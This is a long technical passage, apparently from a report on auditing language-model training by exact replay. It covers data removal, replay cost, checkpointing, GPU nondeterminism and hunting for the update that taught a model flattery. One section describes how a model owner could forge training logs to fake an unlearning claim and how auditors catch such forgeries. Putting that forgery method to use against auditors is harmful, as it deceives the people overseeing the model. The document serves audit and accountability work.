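| 1,013, random | 1,266 | 0 | 3.2358 | 3.1935 |

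A distance of 3.2 across 162 million weights is a typical difference of about 0.00025 per weight. That is small, but it is enough to show that the three rules define three different models.

The distances show that the rules produce different models, but they don't rank the rules, which is why X calls them "non-equivalence witnesses". Slot masking scores zero because the oracle used it. If X had taken the repacked model as the reference, repacking would have scored zero and slot masking would have been up to 3.2 away. The distances also don't measure differences in behavior, since two models can differ in millions of weights and still give much the same answers.

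The distances also don't measure how much the removed data mattered. Filtering out 20 early examples produced almost the same distance as filtering out 1,013 random ones, while filtering out 203 late examples produced a tenth of that distance. The distance seems to depend more on how much time the two runs had to diverge. With a summed loss, dropping an example and giving it zero weight should produce the same gradient, apart from rounding and any random choices that depend on the batch's shape. Much of the distance from filtering therefore probably comes from tiny numerical differences that later training amplified, although X did not separate the causes.

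### Which rule fits which question

Slot masking is the best choice for determining what one past update did to a particular model, because the replay should change as little else as possible. Repacking also regroups all the data after the suspect examples, so the replayed model could differ noticeably from the original even if those examples had no effect.

If the suspect data fills several hundred whole steps, as update 40 might, removing it leaves those steps empty, so we also need a rule for whether to run or skip them. Skipping them seems right here, because a company that had never run update 40 would not have run 300 empty steps in its place. Running them would also reduce $v$ to 74% of its value, which would make the first steps of update 41 about 16% larger for the same $m$. For a single step the choice is less clear, because running the empty step isolates the suspect gradient better.

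Repacking suits a developer who wants to know what a model trained independently without the data would be like, because nobody would train a new model with gaps in its batches. X also considers this kind of retraining appropriate for approximating an independent run. A single repacked run reflects one arbitrary order of the data, so the developer should average the results of several runs with different orders.

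Filtering shows only what would have happened if a data filter had dropped the bad rows just before each step. If the original program averaged its losses, the replay should average the losses over the remaining examples, because such a filter would also have given those examples more weight.

The rules differ most when suspect examples share batches with other examples. If update 40 contains only suspect data, and every later update has its own batches and schedule, no examples need repacking. Removing the update then gives the same program under either rule, provided that both skip the empty steps and reset the random number generators in the same way.

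### Why the final weights cannot prove a removal

Someone who receives only the finished model can't tell which of these rules produced it, or whether anyone removed the data at all. In the one-weight model from the previous section, the deletion replay trained on 2, 2 and 2 and ended at 1.75. Training on the suspect number, 10, and then on −1.5 also ends at exactly 1.75.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) make this argument for real networks in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. An SGD step depends on a batch only through its average gradient, and different batches can have nearly the same average. A dishonest model owner could therefore keep the model unchanged and "forge" the log, replacing each batch that contains the unwanted data with one that would have produced almost the same step. Thudi and colleagues prove that such substitutes become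 easier to find as batches grow, because the average gradients of large batches from the same source lie close together.

They also tried it on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. For a step that had used a certain image, they drew many random batches without that image and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights were only about $10^{-6}$ away from the original weights in L2 distance. Thudi and colleagues conclude that neither the final weights nor a sequence of checkpoints can establish that a model never used some data. In their view, a claim of unlearning has to be about the procedure, which outsiders must be able to audit.

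Later work found forged logs easier to catch than this suggests. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured how much honest recomputations of the same step differ because of hardware and software. Existing forgeries left errors that were often several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor who recomputed the steps would notice them. On the original hardware and software, an auditor could require an exact match. Suliman and colleagues also argue that an exact forgery may be computationally infeasible, because the substitute has to consist of valid data, such as images with permitted pixel values. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) bounds how much of the space of possible data could serve as a forgery. This bound shrinks rapidly as the permitted error falls.

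These replies make a complete log harder to fake, but they don't help an auditor who has only the final weights. *zkUnlearner* (2025) therefore uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets a model owner prove they carried out a computation without revealing the data it used.

X accepts the limit that Thudi and colleagues describe and claims only that a stated program, run from a stated checkpoint, produced the model. A company that tells an auditor it has removed update 40 should make the same limited claim and give the auditor the checkpoint, log, remaining data, code and removal rule needed to repeat the replay.

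## What replay costs over a long update history

A deletion replay repeats every step from the last usable checkpoint to the present, so its cost depends mainly on how long ago the model first trained on the suspect data. Suppose the history has $T$ steps, the suspect data first appears in step $u_{\min}$, and the checkpoint holds the state just before step $k$. The number of steps to repeat is then

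$$T-k = (T-u_{\min}) + (u_{\min}-k)$$

The first term is the number of steps since the suspect data appeared, which doesn't depend on the choice of checkpoint. The second is the number of steps between the checkpoint and the suspect data, which is at most $K-1$ if the run saves a checkpoint every $K$ steps.

Scattered examples are expensive because the replay has to start before the earliest of them. Suppose $m$ examples lie at independent random positions in the history, measured from 0 at the start to 1 at the present. The probability that all of them lie later than position $x$ is $(1-x)^m$, so the average position of the earliest is

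$$\int_0^1 (1-x)^m\,dx = \frac{1}{m+1}$$

If $m$ examples are scattered at random through the update history, replaying from the earliest one covers an expected $m/(m+1)$ of that history. This is 50% for one example, 95.2% for 20 and 99.5% for 203. A company that wanted to remove one user's 20 conversations, scattered over a year of daily updates, should expect to repeat about 348 of the 365 days. The examples in a single update lie close together, so the amount of replay is about the same whether ten or ten thousand of them are suspect.

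### A year of daily updates

Suppose a company updates an 8-billion-parameter model every day for a year, each time on 100 million new tokens, and then suspects the data from day 100. The replay starts from the checkpoint at the end of day 99 and repeats the 266 updates from days 100 to 365. If all of day 100's data is suspect, the deletion replay skips that day's update and runs the other 265.

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter and token, two for the prediction and four for the gradient. The replay therefore needs about

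$$6 \times (8\times10^{9}) \times 10^{8} \times 266 \approx 1.3\times10^{21}$$

operations. A GPU that sustains $4\times10^{14}$ operations per second would take roughly 890 hours. At an assumed price of 3 dollars per GPU-hour, that is about 2,700 dollars. The identity replay costs the same again, but one identity replay from day 100 also covers any later suspect.

The waiting time may be a bigger problem than the price. The steps have to run in order, and X's program does not allow replay on a different number of GPUs, because dividing the work differently could change the rounding. If the company used eight GPUs, each daily update took 25 minutes and the replay takes 4.6 days. By then the company has made several more updates, which it must also replay before putting the new model into service.

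The replay is feasible here because it leaves out the original pretraining. If the company had pretrained the model on 10 trillion tokens, repeating the pretraining would take about 375 times as many operations as replaying the 266 updates.

### How many checkpoints to keep

A checkpoint for exact replay is much larger than the model that users receive. Language models usually compute with weights in BF16, which takes 2 bytes per weight. The optimizer works on a more precise copy in FP32, which takes 4 bytes per weight, and keeps two running averages in the same format. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) counts both copies of the weights and both averages, for a total of 14 bytes per parameter under AdamW. *LLMTailor* (2026) similarly puts a checkpoint at no less than seven times the size of the BF16 model. At 14 bytes per parameter, checkpoints of the company's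 model take up 112 GB a day, or about 41 TB for the year.

The execution log is tiny by comparison. One of X's test runs logged 400 microbatches in 12,800 bytes. If the company's microbatches hold 32,768 tokens each, a year of logs takes about 36 MB, and the tokens take about 150 GB at 4 bytes each.

The company could store less than 41 TB and still replay training exactly. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes checkpoints that omit the BF16 weights, because the program can recompute them from the higher-precision copy. These checkpoints take 12 bytes per parameter, or 1,863 GiB for a model with 166.7 billion parameters. They also keep the recent losses and gradient sizes, which a replay needs if the optimizer uses them to decide which steps to skip. If each daily update starts with empty optimizer averages, the company needs to keep only the weights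 from the end of each day.

Lossy compression is riskier. *Guarded Compression of Adam Optimizer State with Shared-Gradient Bounds* (2026) tests ways of storing the two averages in fewer bytes. After 100 further updates, losses stayed close to those of runs that continued from the full averages. That is good enough for recovering from a crash, but an identity replay from such a checkpoint would no longer match the original run bit for bit. The company could avoid this by also starting every daily update in the original run from the compressed checkpoint, so that both runs contain the same rounding.

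Keeping fewer checkpoints is simpler. The table shows the trade-off for the company's model, with the first checkpoint just before day 1.

| Checkpoint spacing | Storage for the year | Updates to repeat for day 100 | Average extra updates for a random day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 40.9 TB | 266 | 0 |
| 7 days | 5.9 TB | 267 | 3 |
| 30 days | 1.5 TB | 275 | 14 |
| Starting checkpoint only | 0.1 TB | 365 | 182 |

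Saving a checkpoint every 30 days instead of daily cuts storage by 96% and adds an average of 14 updates, or about 48 GPU-hours, to a replay. This makes little difference for an old suspect batch, such as one from day 100, because most of the replay covers the months since then. The difference is much larger for a recent batch. One from day 360 takes 6 updates to replay with daily checkpoints and 35 with 30-day ones. A sensible policy is therefore to keep daily checkpoints for the last few weeks and thin out the older ones.

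We have to choose which checkpoints to delete before we know how long the run will be. *Online Checkpointing with Improved Worst-Case Guarantees* (Bringmann, Doerr and colleagues, 2013) studies a program that can keep only $k$ checkpoints and must overwrite an old one to save a new one. If the run's final length $T$ were known, even spacing would leave gaps of $T/(k+1)$. For any $k$ below 60, the paper gives schedules that always keep the nearest earlier checkpoint within 1.55 times that gap. With 12 checkpoints after 365 days, the replay would start less than 44 days before the suspect batch.

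Developers who save checkpoints only to recover from crashes may not keep them long enough for replay. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a training system whose full checkpoints take 923 GB, compared with about 225 GB for the weights it uses to serve the model. It writes the full checkpoints to a disk inside the training machine in about 70 seconds, but they disappear if someone replaces the machine. A company that wants to replay its training months later has to copy them to storage outside the machine.

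### Searching among several suspects

Suppose the company suspects all 16 updates from day 100 to day 115. One replay without any of them would show whether they matter as a group, but not which of them matter. A separate replay for each would take about 13,800 GPU-hours. Each of these replays would measure the effect of removing one update while the other 15 stay in place, so the 16 effects may not add up to the effect of removing all of them.

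If a single update is responsible, repeatedly halving the set of candidate updates takes less compute than testing each one separately. If the flattery disappears when all 16 are removed, the investigator next removes only eight. The cause is among those eight if the flattery disappears again, and among the other eight if it doesn't. Three more replays narrow the search to one update. The five replays take at most 4,400 GPU-hours, but each has to wait for the result of the one before. On eight GPUs the search would take about 23 days, while 16 separate replays could run in parallel on 128 GPUs and finish in about five days.

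Mathematicians call this kind of search group testing. *On Detecting Some Defective Items in Group Testing* (2023) gives a method that finds $\ell$ culprits among $n$ items in at most $\ell\log_2(n/\ell)+3\ell$ tests, so finding two culprits among 64 would take at most 16 tests. The result assumes that a group tests positive whenever it contains a culprit, but this can fail for training data.

Suppose days 103 and 112 each contain enough flattery to teach the behavior without the other. When the investigator removes days 100 to 107, the model still flatters because of day 112, so the halving rule moves the search to days 108 to 115. Every later replay includes day 103, so the model flatters whatever the investigator removes, and the search ends by wrongly identifying day 115 as the cause. Removing each of the 16 updates in a separate replay would also mislead, because each removal would have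 little or no effect. The flattery disappears only when the investigator removes days 103 and 112 together.

Suppose the flattery appears only if the model has trained on both day 103 and day 112, so that removing either day stops it. Halving finds day 103 and never tests day 112, but separate replays, each leaving out one day, would show a large effect for both.

Delta debugging, a method from software testing, allows for failures with more than one cause. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* describes a procedure that splits the possible causes into parts, tests each part alone, and then tests the full set with each part removed in turn. If the failure still has not appeared, the procedure splits the causes more finely. For replay, each test would keep the chosen suspect batches and remove the other suspects. The search ends with a set of causes from which removing any one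 makes the failure disappear.

Delta debugging can take many tests. *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025) gives the example of an eight-statement program that fails only when the first and last statements are both present. Neither half fails alone, and the search takes 26 tests to find the pair. If the statements were training updates, removing each one separately would have found the same pair in eight tests. The worst case is $n^2+3n$ tests, according to *An Automated Testing and Debugging Toolkit for Gate-Level Logic Synthesis Applications* (2022), or 304 for the 16 updates. Delta debugging can also stop too early, because if days 103 and 112 are each sufficient, it finds only one of them.

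For a handful of suspected updates, the best plan is probably to run one replay that removes them all, plus one replay for each update that removes only that update. If removing them all has a large effect but removing each alone has almost none, some of the updates can substitute for each other. If removing any one of several updates eliminates the behavior, the behavior probably depends on those updates together. Small effects may need repeated replays to average out noise, which multiplies the compute required.

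A replay can also reuse part of an earlier one. If the investigator saves a checkpoint just before day 112 during the replay without day 103, the replay without both days can start from that checkpoint.

### Designs that make removal cheaper

A company can also set up its training in advance so that removals take less computation. X's system can store how each recent step changed the weights. It records which bits changed in every weight, and flipping the same bits again restores the old value exactly. Subtracting a stored numerical change would restore the value only up to rounding. In a small test, lossless compression reduced these stored differences to 70% of their original size. One step's difference for the company's BF16 weights would still take about 11 GB, so it is practical to store them only for a short window of recent steps.

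Undoing steps this way also discards everything the model learned after the suspect step. To restore the effect of the later data, the company has to train on it again. The stored differences therefore work like very closely spaced checkpoints and don't reduce the amount of retraining needed after the suspect step.

Patches can be much smaller in reinforcement learning, but they do not restore the FP32 weights and optimizer state that a replay needs. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of BF16 weights stay the same in a step, because most changes are too small to survive rounding. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a 140 MB patch could replace a 14 GB copy and reproduce the BF16 weights exactly. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, found that a step changed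 about 0.6% of the BF16 weights but over 99% of the FP32 weights.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, also changes far more of the BF16 weights than reinforcement learning does. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) compared models before and after whole training runs and found that supervised fine-tuning typically left 0.6% to 18.8% of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% unchanged. Keeping the BF16 weights of every released version is still worthwhile, because the company can test them for flattery without any training, and a sudden rise in flattery after day 100 would suggest where to start replaying.

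If each update has its own adapter, a small add-on to a frozen base model, the company can remove the update for day 100 by deleting its adapter, without repeating any training steps. X states that this is exact only if the base stayed frozen and nobody merged the adapter into it. The adapters must also be independent. If the company trained day 101's adapter with day 100's switched on, the later adapter still carries some of the suspect data's influence. Training every adapter separately on the base avoids this, but then no update can build on an earlier one. X also suggests a short round of further training after the deletion. An investigator measuring the suspect data's effect should skip this step, because it would add changes that didn't come from the deletion.

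*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran et al., 2019) instead divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. Each model receives its shard in slices, with a checkpoint saved before every new slice, so removing an example means retraining only the model that saw it, from the checkpoint before its slice. With $S$ shards and $R$ slices per shard, this method, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, speeds up a single removal by a factor of at most $(R+1)S/2$. Most of the gain comes from the shards. Slicing alone gives an expected speed-up of at most 1.5 times, partly because the later stages train on all the slices so far and take the most computation.

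If the company spread its daily updates over ten models in turn, the day 100 update would affect only the model that trained on days 10, 20, 30 and so on. A replay would cover 27 updates instead of 266 and take about 90 GPU-hours. But each model would learn from only a tenth of the data, and the company would have to run all ten to answer a question.

The loss of accuracy can be large. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Bourtoule and colleagues found that top-five accuracy (how often the correct category is among the top five guesses) was 16 percentage points lower than with a single model. Averaging the models' predictions instead of counting votes reduced the gap to about 12 points. In another test, which used a pretrained model and ten shards, first-guess accuracy fell by only about 4 points. The time savings also disappeared after about three removal requests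 per shard. *SoK* (2026), a review of unlearning methods, concludes that this trade-off limits SISA's use as models and datasets grow, and cites it as a reason to turn to approximate unlearning.

*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) combines shards with adapters in a method called S³T. Within each shard's model, S³T trains the adapter in one layer on the first slice, then the adapter in the next layer on the first two slices, and so on. To remove data from slice 3, it switches off the adapters for slice 3 and every later slice. Training this way lowered accuracy only slightly. Llama 2 13B scored 51.6 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 51.8 after ordinary fine-tuning. Across 1,000 removal requests on a small image dataset, SISA took 2.8 times as long as S³T, and full retraining took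 25 times as long.

Removing an early slice also removes what the model learned from the later ones. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues reduce this loss by training several copies in advance, each with the slices in a different order. If slice 1 of four becomes suspect, the copy trained in the order 2, 3, 4, 1 loses only its last adapter. The company with daily updates could not do this as the data arrived, because day 365's data did not exist on day 1. The copies would also be poor for attribution, because comparing the original with a copy trained in another order would mix the effect of the suspect data with the effect of the order.

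## Why GPUs can return different bits for the same training step

A GPU can run a training step twice with the same weights, data and random seeds and still produce slightly different results. The GPU rounds the result of almost every addition, so the value of a long sum depends on the order in which it adds the terms. Most training software does not fix that order, because doing so would slow training. An identity replay can therefore fail even when the log and the checkpoint are complete.

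### The order of addition

The 32-bit format FP32 keeps 24 significant binary digits. Around $10^8$ it can represent only every eighth whole number, so adding 1 to $10^8$ gives $10^8$ again:

$$(10^8 + 1) - 10^8 = 0 \qquad (10^8 - 10^8) + 1 = 1$$

In exact arithmetic both results would be 1. In a long sum, most orders of addition leave some rounding error, so the results of two correct programs can easily differ in the last digits.

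A training step contains an enormous number of such sums. Each entry of a matrix product adds up thousands of terms, and the gradient for one weight adds up contributions from every token in the batch. A GPU routine, called a kernel, divides a sum among many threads that run at the same time, then combines their partial results. Two kernels for the same formula may divide the work differently.

The differences start tiny, but later training can amplify them. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) cites an experiment that trained 1,000 small networks without fixing the order of addition. They ended with 1,000 different sets of weights, although their loss curves were indistinguishable. Fixed seeds do not prevent this divergence, so AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* treats seeded training and bitwise determinism as separate goals.

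### Thread timing, kernel choice and software versions

An atomic addition lets many threads add to the same place in memory, one after another, in whatever order they finish, which can change from run to run. Atomic additions are common in the backward pass (the computation of gradients) of attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others.

FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention program, has a deterministic version of the backward pass that adds results in a fixed order, so some threads have to wait for others. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this lowers the pass's throughput by up to 37.9%. Rearranging the work to reduce the waiting made the deterministic pass up to 1.28 times as fast on NVIDIA H800 GPUs. If both maximum figures applied to the same case, the deterministic pass would still run at only about 80% of the speed of the ordinary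 one.

A whole training step slows down less, because this pass is only part of it. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists a reported overhead of 2% for the deterministic mode of Megatron Core, NVIDIA's training software.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese lab DeepSeek's report on its model, describes another remedy. Each of the GPU's processors adds its attention gradients into a separate buffer, and a final step sums the buffers in a fixed order. The model also sends each token to a few of its many specialized subnetworks, which may be on different GPUs. Several GPUs could compete for positions in one receiving buffer, so DeepSeek fixes the order of the tokens beforehand and gives each sender its own space. DeepSeek describes the overhead of its deterministic kernels as minimal.

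The choice of kernel can also vary. Many programs time several kernels when they start and keep the fastest, so a small difference in timing can change the order of addition. Switching off this automatic tuning fixes the choice, but the chosen kernel may be slower. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) cite a performance loss of about 20% for matrix multiplication with a fixed order in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*. They changed a compiler so that it always adds numbers in the same balanced pattern, and 19 of their 27 test kernels came within 10% of the speed of the unrestricted versions. They also built a checker that can prove two compiled kernels return identical bits, so a tuning program can look for the fastest kernel among those that agree.

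Deterministic settings do not always cover every kernel. In *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), researchers reran a language model on an NVIDIA GH200 and got bit-identical results at only 30% of text positions. PyTorch's deterministic mode did not help. They traced the problem to the attention routine in cuDNN, an NVIDIA library. After they disabled that routine, all positions matched, with no loss of speed.

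Software updates are a particular problem when replaying a long history of model updates. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that major updates to kernel libraries changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5%, while minor firmware differences changed nothing. Yang and colleagues add that a new driver can matter even if the program stays the same, because the driver sometimes produces the final machine code. The company with a year of daily model updates would therefore have to replay each day with that day's libraries and driver, so it should archive them along with the log.

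### Repeatable results and results that do not depend on the batch

A deterministic kernel returns the same bits whenever it receives the same input. A batch-invariant kernel also returns the same bits for an example regardless of which other examples are in its batch. Many deterministic kernels are not batch-invariant because they divide the work differently for small and large batches.

Rhyner and colleagues show the difference with Qwen3-8B, an open language model. In deterministic mode, the model gave the same answers each time they asked it 32 questions one by one. Three answers changed when they processed the questions in groups of four, and seven changed when they spread the same groups over four GPUs.

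To achieve batch invariance, DeepSeek replaced NVIDIA's matrix library, cuBLAS, with its own and mostly stopped splitting a single long sum across processors. Batch invariance can slow text generation considerably. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an overhead of 34.35% for SGLang, a program for running language models, down from 61.5% for an earlier implementation. LMSYS used the new version to make reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B fully reproducible.

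A replay from a log usually needs only deterministic kernels, because it processes batches of the same size as the original run. Filtering examples out is an exception because it shrinks the batch. Batch-invariant kernels would remove only part of the resulting difference in rounding. They would keep each remaining example's own result the same, but the gradient for a weight still adds up contributions from all the examples, and the kernel may group those contributions differently once some are missing.

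### Combining results from many GPUs

When several GPUs each process part of a batch, they add up their gradients before updating the weights. The order of addition in NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library, depends on the size of the data, the number of GPUs and the network that connects them. A replay on machines connected by a different network may therefore add the same gradients in a different order.

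Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, measured how much time fixing this order adds. They trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters on six machines of eight H100 GPUs each, always combining the machines' gradients in the same pairs. With two machines, the fixed order took 1.13 times as long as NCCL's ordinary method. With six, it took 3.54 times as long, partly because six machines do not divide evenly into repeated pairs. These figures cover only communication, which took 2.6 seconds of each step on six machines.

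Developers also split individual matrix multiplications across GPUs, so changing the number of GPUs changes where the sums are split. Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model in a 4-bit number format for 200 steps, switching between one, two and four GPUs every 40 steps. With ordinary 4-bit arithmetic, the loss differed from that of a run that stayed on one GPU immediately after the first switch, and the difference later reached 4.2%. Stopping and resuming on one GPU had no effect, so the change in the number of GPUs was responsible.

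CertiSum avoids rounding during the addition. Products of 4-bit numbers have few digits, so FP32 can hold every partial sum exactly, in any order, for 99.2% of the matrix results examined. CertiSum checks which results are sure to be exact and computes the others with a slower exact method. The losses then matched those of the one-GPU run at all 200 steps, and the saved weights and optimizer states matched bit for bit. Training took 11.8 to 60.5% longer than ordinary 4-bit training at larger input sizes and up to 77.3% longer at smaller ones.

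A company can avoid this by replaying with the original number of GPUs in the original layout. But it then has to keep or rent the same kind of machines for as long as it may want to replay.

### Replaying on a different type of GPU

Two types of GPU can disagree even if they receive the numbers in the same order, because they round at different points inside a matrix multiplication. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example with four products:

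$$65504\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 0.001 - 65504\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 0.001$$

The exact result is 0.002. An NVIDIA A100 returns 0.0020, while an NVIDIA L40S returns 0.

The differences add up over a training run. Rhyner and colleagues trained the same model in the 4-bit format on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, using each maker's own software. The losses on the two GPUs differed starting at the first step, typically by about 1% and once by as much as 20%. When they used exact sums, the losses matched at all 200 steps, and so did the final weights and optimizer states.

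Donaghy and colleagues instead wrote every operation to round identically on CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. For example, some hardware computes $a \times b + c$ with one rounding and some with two, so their program always uses two. Apple GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, so the program does this on all hardware. Training was 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than with an optimized PyTorch version of the same model.

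Donaghy and colleagues' tools let anyone repeat a single step on one machine, which works through the 48 GPUs' shares in turn. Repeating the whole run this way would be impractical, because pretraining took 27.8 days on 48 GPUs and would take one such GPU more than three and a half years. They propose that many auditors each check different steps, starting from the published checkpoints. Auditors cannot divide up a deletion replay this way, because after the removal every step starts from weights that nobody has stored.

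All these methods require the original run to have used the special arithmetic too. If an ordinary run used a GPU that is no longer available, an investigator could try to imitate that GPU. Badash and colleagues worked out the internal steps of several NVIDIA GPUs and reproduced their matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor, for matrices up to 4,096 by 4,096. This is not yet enough to reproduce a training run, which also involves other operations and communication between GPUs. Yang and colleagues reconstructed cuBLAS and matched its results bit for bit on H100, GB200 and GB300 GPUs, apart from a bug they found in the library. Their version could help repeat an old run after NVIDIA has changed cuBLAS.

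The evidence for exact deletion replay is thus limited to X's single-GPU runs. Researchers have exactly repeated unchanged training on several GPUs, and Rhyner and colleagues have done so for 200 steps across hardware from different manufacturers. The larger OPEN-1B run allows exact checks of single steps on other hardware. In these multi-GPU tests, no one removed data and then trained to the end.

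### Finding the first operation that differs

When an identity replay fails, the final hashes do not show where the two runs diverged. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao et al., 2026) describes a system that ByteDance uses to find the first operation whose results differ between two training runs.

OpGuard first removes the harmless differences between runs. It holds constant the random choices, the data order, the library kernels and their number formats, and the order in which GPUs combine their results. When the runs start from a checkpoint, it restores all the saved state that affects later steps. If the runs split the model differently, it can make every GPU carry out the unsplit calculation, so the split does not change the order of addition.

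It deliberately does not control thread timing or kernels written by users or other outside developers. Zhou and colleagues argue that a correct kernel should return the same bits whatever the timing, so any remaining difference is evidence of a bug. By this standard, an outside kernel that uses atomic additions is faulty even if its rounding errors are harmless.

OpGuard first uses a short trial run to identify the operations that both programs share, such as an attention block or a normalization. During the full runs, it computes a 32-bit fingerprint of each operation's inputs and outputs. It then matches the two lists of fingerprints, allowing for operations that one program merged or ran slightly earlier, and reports the first pair that differs. Engineers can confirm a suspected difference by comparing all the bytes.

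The fingerprint combines the data using XOR, so flipping any single bit changes it. But swapping two rows of numbers does not, and two identical errors can cancel out, so cryptographic hashes are still the better final test of an identity replay. Training takes about 1.25 to 1.45 times as long in OpGuard's usual mode, and up to 1.95 times as long when every operation is checked. Saving all the intermediate numbers would make training take about 3,000 times as long.

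In one ByteDance run on about a thousand GPUs, an alert about gradient size appeared after more than 3,000 steps. Engineers spent five days changing settings and kernels without finding the cause, a race condition in the backward pass of the embedding table, which turns tokens into numbers. In a race condition, the result depends on which of two threads gets to the data first. Rare combinations of tokens triggered this one.

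The race corrupted a few values on one GPU during the backward pass of step 3,080. The loss at that step still matched a correct run exactly, and at step 3,081 it differed by only 0.00001. The next forward pass used the corrupted weights and spread the error to other GPUs. With OpGuard, engineers found the cause in about 15 minutes. The faulty PyTorch kernel was seven years old and still in use.

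ByteDance's engineers used OpGuard on 20 production failures, and it led them to the faulty operation each time. At least five were race conditions. Another was a checkpoint bug that reset the optimizer's step counter when training resumed, which would also spoil a replay. OpGuard also located the first difference in eight of the ten public bug reports for open-source software on which it was tested.

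Two of the 20 failures came from silent data corruption, in which hardware returns a wrong result without reporting an error. A separate mode runs continuously and adds at most about 1% to training time. It has found 21 machines with this problem, all of which had passed the manufacturers' health checks.

### When the original run contains the fault

An identity replay may fail because of an error in the original run rather than in the replay. If a race or a hardware error changed a few weights at one step of the original run, the final weights reflect that change, and a replay that computes the step correctly will end with different weights.

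Silent data corruption mainly affects very large runs. Veit cites six interruptions that Meta attributed to it while training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs for 54 days. At that rate, the company's replay from day 100, which took 890 GPU-hours, would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of such an interruption. The risk of corruption is higher, because this count leaves out errors that did not stop the training. According to the web page *silent data corruption*, Google has seen such corruption every week or two in its training runs and used deterministic replay to recalculate the affected weight updates.

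The investigator should first run the identity replay a second time. If the two replays differ, something in the present setup still varies between runs, such as the order of addition. If they match each other but not the original, the hardware or software has changed since the original run, or something went wrong in that run. Comparing the replay with the original's saved checkpoints then narrows down when the two runs diverged.

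Hashes from the original run narrow it down further. Donaghy and colleagues hashed the complete state after every step, which would identify the exact step. This took about 6 seconds per step and reduced training speed by 22% on six machines, although they expect a faster method to remove most of the slowdown. A company could save time by hashing only every hundredth step.

A replay may not reproduce the fault. One silent corruption at ByteDance appeared in a run on 1,024 machines but not in a replay on 512, because the replay left out the faulty machine. Observing a race condition can also prevent it. When Zhou and colleagues used a tracing method that made the GPUs wait for each other, four of the 20 bugs no longer occurred.

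If the fault happened before the suspect batch, the investigator can start from a checkpoint saved between the fault and the batch. That checkpoint already contains the corrupted weights, so both replays start with them.

A fault after the suspect batch is harder to handle. To reproduce the original model, the identity replay would need a record of the corrupted values. The deletion replay reaches that step with different weights, and no record can show how a race would have affected them. The investigator could copy the same error into the deletion replay, but that would assume the same error would have occurred without the batch.

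A practical alternative is to compare the deletion replay with the identity replay that failed to match. Neither has the fault, so the difference between them measures the suspect batch's effect in a corrected version of the run. If the model from the identity replay flatters users as much as the original did, this comparison is probably a good guide to the batch's effect on the original model. If it flatters much less, the fault may have contributed to the flattery.

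*Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics* studies hardware faults by comparing deterministic training on faulty machines with the same training on healthy ones. It finds that the damage depends strongly on how stable the training is. An investigator who suspects a hardware fault could measure its effect by repeating the run with all the same data and changing only the machine.

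## Randomness that was never logged and what replay can still show

An identity replay can fail even if the hardware repeats every operation exactly, because the original run may have depended on random choices that nobody recorded. X's program logs every seed and the full order of the data, but most training software saves checkpoints so that a run can continue after a crash. The continued run only has to train about as well as an uninterrupted one, so these checkpoints often omit details that an exact replay needs.

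### What ordinary checkpoints omit

A random number generator has an internal state that changes with every number it produces. According to the Kempner Institute's documentation page *Train state*, the training framework KempnerForge saves the states of four generators: Python's, NumPy's, and PyTorch's separate generators for the CPU and GPU. Lightning AI's *Saving and loading checkpoints (basic)* lists the weights, optimizer state, learning rate schedule and progress counters among the contents of a checkpoint in PyTorch Lightning, another framework, but it lists no generator states.

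If a replay starts with the wrong generator state, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, will differ from the first step. In a layer of 4,000 units with 10% dropout, the original run and the replay would each switch off about 400 units, with only about 40 in common. Hugging Face's *Trainer features* describes another source of randomness, an option called NEFTune that adds random noise to the numbers representing each token during fine-tuning. If a run uses no such methods and its data order is known, the missing generator states may not matter.

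The program also needs a record of which example comes next. KempnerForge can save the data loader's position, but its standard training script doesn't, so after a crash the model may train again on a few batches it has already seen. The Kempner Institute considers this harmless for most pretraining, but it matters for attribution. If the suspect batch is among the repeated ones, the model trained on it twice, and a deletion replay that follows the planned order would remove only one of the two uses.

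The replay therefore has to repeat the original run's restarts as well as its steps. NVIDIA's *Checkpointing*, which documents the training software Megatron Bridge, says a checkpoint can either continue a run in full or supply only the weights for a new one. If the company started each update from only the previous update's weights, its replay must also discard the optimizer state at those points. With Megatron Bridge's common settings, a new run in the same working directory may automatically continue from an old checkpoint, even if nobody requested it.

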